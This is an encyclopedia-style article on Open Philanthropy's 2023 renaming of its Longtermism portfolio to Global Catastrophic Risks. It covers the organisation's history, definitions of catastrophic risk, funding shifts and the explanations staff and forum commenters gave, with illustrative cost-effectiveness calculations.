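# Open Philanthropy's 2023 change of name from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks"

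## Open Philanthropy and the names it used before 2023

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. From 2021 it divided its giving between two large portfolios of programs. "Global Health and Wellbeing" covered global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and similar work. "Longtermism" covered risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and pandemics, as well as grants to bring people into those fields. In 2023 the organisation renamed the Longtermism portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", which a staff member pointed out was a return to an older name. The known official explanations are a short forum comment from October 2023 and a footnote from March 2024. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good and put them into practice, have disagreed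 about what the change meant.

### The organisation and its funders

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky founded with Elie Hassenfeld. In a talk published by GiveWell (2018), Karnofsky said that GiveWell began with the problem of a donor who has perhaps $5,000 to give and a few hours to think about it. Some years later he met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who wanted to give away possibly billions of dollars within their lifetimes. Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. He and Tuna gave through their foundation, Good Ventures, which GiveWell (2017) describes as its partner in Open Philanthropy.

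The joint work was called GiveWell Labs until August 2014, when it became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that "open" meant open to many possible causes and open about the work. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that it legally separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017. Tuna and Moskovitz remained the main funders throughout. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the organisation had helped them give more than $4 billion by November 2025.

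Staff chose causes before grants. They asked of each problem how many people a success would affect and how deeply (importance), how little money others already put into it (neglectedness), and whether more money could bring progress (tractability). Then they hired a specialist to lead the work with wide latitude. Under this approach, which Karnofsky called "hits-based giving", the organisation would, like a venture capitalist, back many projects that fail for the sake of a few very large successes. In 2017, he and Tuna approved the grants, and they wanted to be convinced of the case for half of a program officer's spending. For another 40%, they only needed to see how someone who knew the field better might agree, and the last 10% was largely at the officer's discretion. Because officers had so much say over grants, the choice of causes and the principle for comparing them mattered a great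 deal.

### Longtermism, existential risk and global catastrophic risk

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the term in October 2017. The view does not specify which problems its supporters should work on.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of severe harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed everyone would be both a global and an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population in about four years, according to estimates cited in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015), but humanity recovered, so it was a global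 catastrophe and not an existential one.

Open Philanthropy has defined global catastrophic risks (GCRs) in different ways. Its 2014 definition was based on lasting consequences and was much closer to the meaning of existential risk. On a later web page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, staff define GCRs only by scale, as risks that "could endanger billions of people".

### "Global catastrophic risks", 2014 to 2017

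The category was in use by February 2014, when the team published a brief investigation of global catastrophic risks that was still on Open Philanthropy's website years later (Open Philanthropy, 2014). The case for working on these risks did not depend on longtermism. A major pandemic or a nuclear war is improbable in any given year, but would be so destructive that the expected harm is substantial, and other institutions may neglect the risk because it is improbable and unprecedented. In its early work on the subject, GiveWell added that a risk could deserve a philanthropist's attention even if its effects did not hold humanity back for centuries, since governments and companies have too little incentive to guard against unlikely harms that everyone would share.

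A fuller statement in June 2014 introduced the long term. This was *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, by Alexander Berger, who was then on GiveWell's staff and later ran Open Philanthropy. He defined GCRs as risks "bad enough to change the very long-term trajectory of humanity" for the worse. The outcomes he included ranged from a sharp slowdown in the growth of living standards to the collapse of industrial civilisation or extinction. By that definition, a repeat of the Black Death would count only if it permanently changed the course of history.

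Berger then assessed the category on the usual three criteria. On importance, he noted that natural risks such as asteroids kill few people in expectation, perhaps hundreds or thousands a year. The case for working on GCRs therefore rested on new technologies, which might be much more dangerous, and on the very long-term effects of a catastrophe, whose weight depends on how much one values future generations. GCRs also did well on neglectedness, partly because future generations cannot hold today's institutions to account. They did badly on tractability because a philanthropist would struggle to know whether the work was reducing the risk at all. Berger tentatively concluded that their importance and neglectedness outweighed this weakness.

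His provisional ranking put biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) second, and AI third, with a smaller budget than the other two. Karnofsky wrote in a note added to the post that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did, because he thought the stakes justified the work even if it was unlikely to have an effect. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy still ranked biosecurity first, but staff now called AI "highly important and worthy of investment", after a conference at which many experts had agreed that research on its risks was worth doing. The abstract of Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) lists two focus areas, biosecurity and AI, which were also the core of the portfolio that the organisation renamed in 2023.

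Nick Beckstead, who worked on these risks at the project, gave the category its most careful defence in August 2015. He wrote for readers who already believed that the very long-run future outweighs other moral considerations. He said many such people thought that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, and that philanthropists should therefore concentrate almost entirely on events that could kill everyone. He said these included some people at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two research groups concerned with extinction risks.

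Beckstead accepted the premise about the future but rejected the conclusion. He distinguished "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which kill everybody, and asked how much each adds to the risk that humanity never fulfils its potential. Extinction adds its full probability. A level 1 event adds its probability multiplied by the probability that civilisation never fully recovers. If, to use invented figures, a level 1 event were twenty times as likely as extinction and one such event in twenty did permanent damage, the two would add equally to the risk. Beckstead offered no such figures, but he judged the two totals to be at least "in the same ballpark" for almost every risk he knew of, and therefore recommended a "dual focus".

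The argument is weakest on the chance of failing to recover, which Beckstead called highly uncertain. Since historians disagree about what caused the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries, he argued, nobody can be confident that this progress would survive an unprecedented shock. Past disasters offer little reassurance, because the world wars and the influenza of 1918 each killed roughly 5% of the world's population or less, and the Black Death struck before the rapid progress began. He suggested that a disaster could destroy the institutions and unwritten know-how on which science depends, or leave authoritarian states dominant when dangerous technologies arrive. But it might also serve as a warning, or delay those technologies until societies were wiser. Beckstead thought such benefits smaller than the harms, but admitted that he had not fully explained why.

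He made an exception for AI, where he thought outright extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe. His argument is therefore a weaker reason for a broad category in AI than in pandemics. He also mentioned, but did not develop, some practical reasons for the dual focus. Preventing the likelier disasters may attract broad support more easily, and a funder may be unsure whether long-term potential is the right thing to maximise.

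Beckstead's post matters for the later dispute because he defended work on GCRs from a premise that people would soon call longtermist. In 2015, funders of work on "global catastrophic risks" already justified it largely by its importance for the far future, so using that name for a portfolio is by itself weak evidence that the people running it have given up longtermism.

### From a "long-termist" worldview to a "Longtermism" portfolio

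In his talk of 4 December 2017, which GiveWell transcribed, Karnofsky still used the older term, speaking of "global catastrophic risks" that could derail civilisation for many future generations. He did not use the word "long-termist", but he described a problem that the word would soon be used to frame. The problem was whether a funder whose grant helps to prevent such an event should count seven billion people helped, or the vastly larger number who might one day exist.

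Open Philanthropy was using the word "long-termist" by January 2018, when it published Karnofsky's update on how it would divide money between causes. He used it to describe a "worldview", his term for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The long-termist worldview combined a moral claim with a willingness to act on speculative estimates of how philanthropy might affect the size and quality of a distant civilisation. The moral claim was that bringing about a happy life that would not otherwise exist counts for at least 1% as much as turning an existing person's life from a poor one into a happy one. He contrasted this with a "near-termist" worldview, which might count only good that one could in principle observe within about 50 years, or might cap the number of future people considered at 10 to 100 times the present population.

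Karnofsky did not want to choose between the worldviews. Scoring every grant in a single unit would probably have put all the money behind one of them, and he doubted that a fair common unit existed. He proposed dividing the capital into separate "buckets", each with its own standard for grants, and expected the long-termist buckets to receive at least half of the total. Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision.

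In July 2014, he had written in a post on Open Philanthropy's website that even someone who fully accepted the case for the far future had good reason to consider "shorter-term, more tangible" giving. By 2018 he placed substantially more weight on the long-termist view. He put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would eventually conclude that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than the number of present lives saved would imply.

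In this scheme, long-termism was the standard for judging grants, and reducing global catastrophic risks (GCRs) was the class of work that seemed to best meet it, so "long-termist" did not replace "global catastrophic risks". Karnofsky thought one could also argue for other causes on long-termist grounds, such as international peace. He added that sufficiently large reductions in GCRs could be worth funding for the benefit of the current generation alone. A funder could therefore reject long-termism and still support much of the same work.

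Staff went on using both "near-termist" and "long-termist", as in Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. Open Philanthropy divided its leadership along these lines in June 2021, when Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO* that Berger would join him as chief executive. Karnofsky kept responsibility for biosecurity, AI and the effort to get more people working to safeguard the long-run future. Berger took global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, among other causes.

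The announcement also retired the term "near-termism". Karnofsky said that "Global Health and Wellbeing" described the outcomes Berger's team sought, and that "near-termism" wrongly suggested the team did not value future generations. He said the real differences were in method. Berger's team gave more weight to evidence and track record, and expected recognisable results within about ten years. The longtermist team worked where evidence was thin, and some of its key premises might not become clear for decades. It tended to judge a grant by how much it raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future", whereas Berger's team tended to ask how much a grant would increase wellbeing or health, measured for instance in years of life.

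Berger's half now had a name taken from its outcomes, while Karnofsky's half kept one taken from a philosophical view. In the announcement, he did not discuss whether that name should change too. In 2018, the word "longtermism" had described one worldview among several. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* (Karnofsky and Berger, 2022) used it with a capital letter as the name of a portfolio that made up half the organisation's programs, and defined it as the work "to raise the probability of a very long-lasting and positive future".

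The word "longtermism" reached a much wider public in 2022. In August, MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book arguing for longtermism, amid heavy press coverage. In November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes, and the FTX Future Fund had paid for longtermist projects, so the field lost a major funder within days.

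## What the documents show about the change

### When the name changed

Open Philanthropy changed the portfolio's name between late May and late September 2023. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, published on 10 May, still used the name "Longtermism portfolio". In its newsletter of 25 May, Open Philanthropy (2023) linked to that review, listed some new grants under "Effective Altruism Community Growth" and mentioned no new name. On 2 June, the program officer Claire Zabel (2023) still called her team "Longtermist EA Community Growth" in *EA and Longtermism*, but she had drafted the essay in July 2022 and may not have updated the name.

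Open Philanthropy was using the new name by 26 September 2023, the date its *Research & Updates* page gives for a post titled "New Roles on Our Global Catastrophic Risks Team". Three days later, Open Philanthropy (2023) advertised the same jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum. The jobs page described the Global Catastrophic Risks team as "formerly known as the Longtermism team". A footnote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) confirms that the name changed in 2023.

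Documents from the months in between do little to narrow the range. Organisations in the movement send their news to a monthly digest on the forum. The July edition, *EA Organization Updates* (Lizka and Addison, 2023), included Open Philanthropy's request for information about germ-killing ultraviolet light and a report on how quickly AI might advance. Open Philanthropy's August news was about staff changes. Karnofsky (2023) announced the main one on 27 July in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, but used neither name for the portfolio. The name could still have changed as early as June, since organisations choose what to send and a new name for an internal division may not have seemed like news.

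Labels on individual grants and posts don't show when the name changed. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2023), a page about a July 2023 grant to a provider of online courses, uses the new wording, "global catastrophic risk reduction", but staff may have written the description after the funder made the award in July. Open Philanthropy also filed a podcast episode from 19 May 2023 under "Global Catastrophic Risks" on its website, probably because staff relabelled older items after the change.

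Open Philanthropy seems not to have announced the change separately. None of the titled entries in its list of publications from May to November 2023 is about the renaming. Its autumn newsletter advertised more than 20 positions across "our Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio" without mentioning the recent name change. By contrast, when Karnofsky retired the term "near-termism" in 2021, he gave his reasons in a blog post. In 2023 outsiders could learn of the change from job advertisements, and staff explained it in October after a forum user asked.

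### What Open Philanthropy renamed

Open Philanthropy renamed the portfolio, the group of staff who worked on it, and one of the teams within it. The AI and biosecurity programs kept their names.

| Unit | Name in May 2023 | Name in autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks |
| Staff of the portfolio | Longtermism team | Global Catastrophic Risks team |
| Team that brings people into the field | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
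| AI program | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | No change |
| Biosecurity program | Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness | No change |
| Team that compares possible causes | None | Global Catastrophic Risks Cause Prioritization |

In October, Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance, said the cause prioritisation team had existed for only "a couple months". He was answering questions in *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), a forum session for people interested in the jobs.

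The capacity building team's new name dropped both "longtermism" and "effective altruism". Open Philanthropy kept the second term for a sister program that supported effective altruist projects in health and animal welfare, which Berger still listed in March 2024 as "Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing)". The renamed team also continued to offer some of the same funding. Before the change, it ran a fellowship for organisers of university groups and paid for translations of writing about effective altruism. In spring 2024 Open Philanthropy was still inviting applications for both, and the translation grants now explicitly covered AI safety and global catastrophic risks as well.

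The definitions changed more than the work did. Berger's 2014 definition covered only events that would alter humanity's very long-term course. On the 2023 jobs page, staff described the team's aim as reducing the chances of "events that might cause major harm on a global scale", with no condition about how long the harm lasts. The influenza of 1918 easily fits that description but would probably have failed Berger's test. The capacity building team set a higher threshold, at billions of people, but also didn't require permanent harm. The purposes it gave for its work still included a long-term one, "protecting the future of human civilization".

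Read literally, the definition on the jobs page would cover large wars, famines and perhaps a severe financial crisis. Open Philanthropy did not widen its portfolio to match, and its main subjects were still AI and biosecurity, as they had been in 2016. The 2023 wording is therefore a poor guide to which causes the organisation would fund.

Some of the old vocabulary also stayed on the website. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy's website still listed a $163,830 grant to the researcher Rose Hadshar within its "focus area of longtermism". On another grant page, Good Ventures described the community-building work as growing the number of people who try "to improve the long-run future". In September 2023, the month the new name appeared, the forum digest described a career funding program as being for people who could help reduce global catastrophic risks "or otherwise improve the long-term future".

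### The money before and after

According to Berger, the longtermist portfolio's grantmaking increased more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of program staff only doubled. Even so, through 2022, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's total funding went to Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) and about 30% to longtermist areas. Berger said a shortage of good opportunities had been the main limit on longtermist spending. In 2022 the organisation recommended more than $650 million in grants across both portfolios, up from roughly $400 million in 2021.

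In late 2022 staff began reviewing how to divide money between the two portfolios, to make a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz. Berger explained in May 2023 that the longtermist programs had matured and could use more money well. Open Philanthropy's available assets had also lost almost half their value during 2022, so more money for one portfolio now meant less for the other. He expected to have an updated "house view" by the end of 2023. The review began months before the new name appeared, and Berger publicly described it in the old vocabulary, as a question of how to divide funds "across worldviews".

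In March 2024, Berger reported that Open Philanthropy would aim to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks (GCRs) over the next few years if it found enough grants above its cost-effectiveness bar, the minimum good per dollar it will accept from a grant. It had raised the bar for GCR grants after FTX collapsed and decided to keep it there. He estimated that the pool of opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, but saw preliminary signs of a slowdown. If growth stopped, the organisation would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and it had not decided which.

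Open Philanthropy cut its support for charities recommended by GiveWell from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year. It planned to maintain or increase spending through its own Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) programs, so the cut did not simply move money from health to catastrophic risk. Berger wrote that the plans for both portfolios stayed within the range the organisation had communicated over the years. He expected to revisit the allocation before the end of 2026.

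Spending on GCRs changed little in the year of the renaming. Open Philanthropy had paused new commitments in the portfolio and lifted the pause early in 2023, but Berger wrote that the expansion that year was "more about staffing than funding" and that grantmaking on catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet".

In the September hiring post, Open Philanthropy said its teams had turned down potentially promising grants because nobody had time to investigate them. It also thought it was probably spending tens of millions of dollars less well than it could if staff had more time to examine the options. The AI governance program alone aimed to distribute more than $100 million a year. By March 2024, Berger expected the hiring round to add ten to fifteen staff.

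In spring 2024 the capacity building team reported that it had made more than 1,080 grants worth over $350 million. By May 2025 Open Philanthropy put the totals at more than 1,270 grants and $440 million, an increase of roughly $90 million in about a year. The team kept giving at scale after its name lost the words "effective altruism" and "longtermism", but the totals cannot show whether its giving sped up or slowed down without a comparable figure for the years before 2023.

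### Why the name cannot explain the budget

Berger attributed the decision to spend more on GCRs to three other events, all of which happened within about a year of the renaming.

The collapse of FTX removed a funder that Open Philanthropy had expected to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to GCR work. Berger estimated that the loss cut the field's expected future funding by more than half. Where staff lack clear data, they assume that the benefit of grants grows with the logarithm of the money in a field, so the benefit of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the field's funding. On that assumption, the best remaining opportunities became more than twice as cost-effective when FTX failed, whatever anyone believed about future generations. The factor of two is only a rough guide, because the logarithm is a rule of thumb and the forecast of tens of billions was, as Berger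 conceded, badly wrong.

FTX also accounts for the higher bar. Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some GCR funding in the FTX years. His example was Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford meant as a hub for people working on GCRs. Open Philanthropy had paid for its purchase when money for the field looked abundant. After FTX collapsed, the grant would no longer have met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner, the charity Effective Ventures, to sell. Berger explained the sale by cost and reputation, rather than as a retreat from longtermist community building.

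Open Philanthropy's available funds fell by roughly half in 2022, largely because of the price of Meta shares, and by March 2024 were still about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. With less to give, Open Philanthropy roughly doubled the bar for GHW grants, to about one extra year of healthy life for every $50. Berger argued that a fall in assets should reduce GHW spending more than GCR spending, because most health grants are close to the bar while GCR grants are spread far above and below it. If, to use invented figures, the health grants all scored between 100 and 115 and the GCR grants between 10 and 1,000, raising the bar from 100 to 120 would eliminate every health grant but only a few GCR grants. A fall in share prices can therefore increase the proportion of money going to GCRs without any change in anyone's philosophy.

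Interest in AI also surged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The risks of AI were getting far more attention, but Berger still saw little philanthropic money from other funders for reducing them. Governments were passing laws and setting up AI safety institutes, so a grant might achieve more. Berger added that the pace of progress had raised his estimate of how much was at stake.

The decision-makers also changed. Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023, and Karnofsky, who had led the longtermist half, moved to a role concerned only with AI. Tuna and Moskovitz became more involved, and Berger warned that some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone would now reflect the funders' views. If the pattern of grants did shift after 2023, these changes are another possible cause.

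Because so much was happening at once, a rise or fall in the portfolio's total spending provides almost no evidence about the name change. A better test would be to compare, before and after 2023, the grants that make sense only if the far future matters a great deal. The budget alone shows no change in 2023, which fits Cotra's statement in October of that year that the new name reflected no "sharp break" in practice.

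### The label since 2024

In 2025 Open Philanthropy's website grouped four programs under "Global Catastrophic Risks": AI, biosecurity, capacity building and forecasting. On 15 October that year, the organisation changed the AI program's name from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI" ("transformative" meaning powerful enough to reshape society). This time it published its reasons. *AI Program Update* (2025) says that some people had mistaken the organisation for an opponent of AI or of technological progress in general, and that the old name did not cover everything staff hoped to support.

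Staff said they would not leave any area of grantmaking or change how they chose grants, and that the "vast majority" of the program's funding was still for preventing catastrophes. They argued that markets neglect this work because its benefits are shared by everyone, and that competition gives AI developers a reason to invest too little in safety. But they wanted room to fund work on achieving unusually good outcomes from AI. That work fits awkwardly under "global catastrophic risks", since the world could miss those outcomes without suffering a catastrophe. Staff noted that one could describe the work as reducing the risk of missing those outcomes, but they preferred a name that was easier to understand.

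A month later Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, which now presents its programs as funds. In April 2026 most of its work on GCRs was under two funds without "global catastrophic risks" in their names, Navigating Transformative AI and Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness. A third fund still had the phrase in its name, and Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes it as covering work outside the other two. Eli Rose was on that fund's team, and his title was still program director for "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Coefficient Giving credited the fund with more than 250 grants and $400 million, but these figures are not comparable with the capacity building team's earlier totals.

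On the fund's page, Coefficient Giving defines these risks as threats of grave, possibly irreversible worldwide harm, such as a pandemic that collapses the world economy. The definition again mentions permanent harm but does not require it. The fund pays for academic research, fellowships and career changes, and for projects that "strengthen the effective altruism movement". The capacity building team had dropped effective altruism from its name in 2023.

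## The reasons staff gave, and whether they hold

### The official explanation

In a forum session with Ajeya Cotra and her colleagues in October 2023, Tom Barnes asked why "Longtermism" had become "GCRs" and how this would change the organisation's strategy. Cotra, who led the work on technical AI safety, replied on 24 October that staff did not think people needed "a long-termist philosophical stance" to work on risks from AI and biology, and had changed the name to reflect that. She said they had chosen the new name "from among a few contenders after a survey process". Since they were working much as before, she did not think the change implied any particular shift in strategy. Luke Muehlhauser added later that day that "GCRs" had been the original name for this part of the organisation.

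Cotra did not say who answered the survey, what the questions were or which names lost. Her answer doesn't show whether staff surveyed one another, probably to find a name that described their work accurately, or surveyed outsiders, possibly to find one that appealed to them.

Berger gave a second explanation in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's March 2024 annual review. He wrote that the new name better reflected the organisation's view that AI risk and biorisk "aren't only 'long-term' issues", since both could threaten many people's lives in the near future.

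The two explanations are compatible but different. Berger's is about when a catastrophe might happen, and Cotra's is about what someone has to believe to work on preventing it. A person could agree with Berger that an engineered pandemic might strike within ten years and still think the money would do more good elsewhere unless future generations count.

Cotra's claim is easy to defend as she worded it, because it requires only that some people have good reasons to work on these risks without being longtermists. Neither Cotra nor Berger made the stronger claim that these grants do at least as much good as grants for health or animal welfare even if future generations count for nothing. A funder would need that claim to drop longtermism altogether.

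### Zabel's case for talking about the risks directly

Four months before Cotra's answer, Zabel published a much longer argument for the same modest claim. The essay began as a 2022 memo for people attending a retreat, and she labelled it her own hypothesis, not an official position. It was about how to recruit people, and she did not discuss what to call the portfolio. It therefore shows how one team leader was thinking, but is only indirect evidence of why the organisation changed the name.

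In her title, Zabel called effective altruism and longtermism "not a crux for saving the world". A crux is a belief that would change one's conclusion if it changed. Many of her readers had accepted the general principles of effective altruism, then the arguments about the far future, and only then decided to work on existential risks from AI or pandemics, and they were now leading recruits through the same steps. Zabel worried that this lost capable people who found the ideas too utilitarian or philosophical. She also thought "longtermism" suggested sustainability and distant concerns, which was misleading if the worry was about technology that might arrive soon. Berger makes much the same complaint in his footnote.

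She asked her readers to imagine waking up without their memories and learning that existential risks might be imminent. She thought they would be unlikely to decide that the best way to find help was to teach people moral philosophy first. Instead, they would say that a small group doing reckless things with technology might kill you and your family, and that it is good to try to stop them.

Zabel accepted that the old approach had made more sense ten years earlier, when the risks seemed remote and people were more likely to need an unusual philosophy to care about them. Since then, AI had advanced quickly and visibly, and more credible people had argued for worrying about it. COVID-19 had made man-made pandemics easier to imagine, and respected institutions had handled it worse than many people expected. In the 2023 version, she wrote that progress in AI now seemed to her the strongest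 of these considerations.

She had other reasons too. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem. Some people working on global health or animal welfare felt that being associated with existential risk was hurting their reputations, and separate brands might help them. People with no interest in effective altruism already produced much of the value in those two fields, so she saw no reason they couldn't do the same for existential risk.

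The counterargument she took most seriously was that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity risks who had been drawn in by the "existential risk" message alone, though she thought this was less true by 2023. A surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. Others had told her that they particularly wanted people with altruistic and cosmopolitan values working on powerful technology. She also considered whether "existential risk" was itself too abstract and recruiters should just talk about AI or biology. She thought some should, but that a broader label was still useful for introducing the background ideas.

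Zabel did not want people to stop using the words "longtermism" and "effective altruism", which she thought the movement was stretching "to a moderate degree". She proposed moving a medium-sized part of the effort away from outreach based on effective altruism for a few years, not ending that outreach. She also denied that reducing existential risk would always serve longtermists' goals. For example, the wellbeing of digital minds might turn out to matter more than preventing AI from escaping human control, and the two aims might conflict. Someone who cared only about existential risk would then be a less reliable ally.

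The most persuasive replies took up this last concern. A commenter writing as OllieBase found her argument "basically right", but asked what would have happened if effective altruists had settled in the early 2010s on telling people only that some charities are extremely effective and that donating to them is a great opportunity. That message would have been true and easy to grasp, but a movement built on it might have taken much longer to notice AI or pandemics. Jelle Donders added that people looking for the most valuable work will take existential risk seriously for as long as it deserves it, while people recruited only to fight existential risk have no particular reason to move on if something else becomes more important.

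These replies count more against a movement that changes its whole message than against a funder that renames a portfolio. Recruits to a movement mostly hear its message, whereas Open Philanthropy still had staff whose job was to compare causes, including the new team within the renamed portfolio.

Another commenter, JBentham, countered Zabel's point about honesty by writing that it could also be dishonest to work out how to get people to do things "on grounds we don't ourselves find to be the most compelling". JBentham thought recruiters could avoid this by being open about their own views while appealing to people who held different ones.

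Zabel had recommended the term "existential risk", but Open Philanthropy chose "global catastrophic risks". In a comment the day after Zabel published, Jaime Sevilla said that "existential risk" carried unnecessary baggage of its own. Sevilla thought people could reach most of the same conclusions by talking about global catastrophic risks and applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### How much a grant would have to achieve

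A calculation with invented figures shows what the stronger claim would require. At Open Philanthropy's 2024 bar of about $50 per healthy year of life, a $100 million health grant must add 2 million healthy years. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, and each would lose 30 healthy years, for a total of 24 billion. A $100 million grant to prevent it would meet the same bar if it cut the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 12,000 (2 million divided by 24 billion).

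How hard that is depends on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with. If the chance was 1%, the grant would have to remove about 1/120 of that risk. At that rate, $12 billion would eliminate it.

The required cut is smaller if the catastrophe is worse or if future people count. In the last row of the table, the event that kills 800 million people also has a 1 in 100 chance of ending a future in which a trillion more people would each have lived 60 healthy years. At 100 million births a year, a trillion people would be born in 10,000 years, so this is a short future by the standards of longtermist writing.

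| Illustrative case | Expected healthy years lost | Cut in probability that $100 million must buy |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million deaths, no future people counted | 24 billion | 1 in 12,000 |
| 8 billion deaths, no future people counted | 240 billion | 1 in 120,000 |
| 800 million deaths, with a 1% chance of losing the future described above | 624 billion | 1 in 312,000 |

Counting future people makes the test 26 times easier to pass in this example, and a longer future would make it easier still. How much to count them is an ethical question. Lewis (2018) observed in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that the usual case for the far future treats creating a person who will have 50 happy years as equal to adding 50 happy years to an existing life, and that many people disagree. Even counting future people equally may not make preventing extinction the top priority. *Is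 Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) uses standard models of population change to challenge the view that it does.

The first two rows also assume that the victims are alive today, which is less true the later the catastrophe comes. Berger's point about timing therefore supports Cotra's point about philosophy, because the case for preventing a nearer catastrophe depends less on people who are not yet born. But none of these calculations shows whether $100 million can reduce the risk by 1 in 12,000, or by 1 in 312,000.

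The cost-benefit argument that Sevilla mentioned comes from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Shulman and Thornley combine these into at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. On those figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

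They then consider measures the United States government could take, including prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such an event would kill at least five people in nine, this reduction in risk would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life saved, the Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share, $517 billion, exceeds the cost without counting foreigners or future generations.

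The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best estimate is 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. The paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, so it is not an outside check on the organisation's reasoning.

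If they are right, governments spend far too little on these risks, whatever one thinks of longtermism. But the measures would still be too expensive to compete with a philanthropist's other options. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If each death means losing 30 healthy years, as in the example above, that is about $2,700 per year of life, more than 50 times what Open Philanthropy would pay in its health grants. With the 0.5-point estimate, it is still about eleven times what Open Philanthropy would pay. The government and philanthropic tests differ so much because American agencies value a life at millions of dollars, while a donor can save one in a poor country for a few thousand.

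But a philanthropist could pay for only the best measures in the set, which Shulman and Thornley expect to do much better than the average. A grant that persuaded a government to adopt one of them could also cost a small fraction of what the measure costs, though nobody can say in advance which grants will succeed.

### Compared with helping people and animals alive today

A month after Cotra's answer, Barnes returned to the subject in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023), where he raised several objections to the move from longtermism to GCRs. In one, he doubted that reducing GCRs did more for those alive today than improving their lives directly. He guessed that relieving the suffering of farmed animals did more good than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the risk of such a catastrophe was so hard to influence, but he said he had not done the calculations.

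Barnes also considered what would follow if he was wrong, and work on GCRs was the best use of money even for someone who cares only about the present generation. Donors in the movement, including Open Philanthropy, have divided their giving between causes partly because they are unsure which worldview is right. That justification would then fail, and Barnes asked why anyone who accepted this claim about GCRs would still give to global health or animal charities.

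Vanessa Kosoy, who works on technical AI safety, replied that she was not a longtermist and that there were others like her in the field or ready to join it. Barnes asked whether she thought impartial donors with almost no belief in longtermism would do more good by giving to work on AI and other GCRs than to animals or global health. Kosoy said yes, and added that people who favour their own family or country also have a reason to care, since an event that killed most people would kill most of whichever group they favoured. Her own case is good evidence for what Cotra actually said, but she gave no figures to support her opinion on the stronger claim about where donors would do more good.

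Ian David Moss cited rough estimates from the Effective Institutions Project, which he wrote had shown GCR prevention to be "tough to beat" even when staff counted only the effects of the next ten years. He thought people had misunderstood why global health has such a good reputation. In his view, a respected charity evaluator had chosen it from among causes with strong evidence, and donors who did not insist on such evidence would find many other options that looked competitive. But the estimates left out animal welfare, the alternative Barnes thought best, and Moss said they required a tolerance for "wide uncertainty bands".

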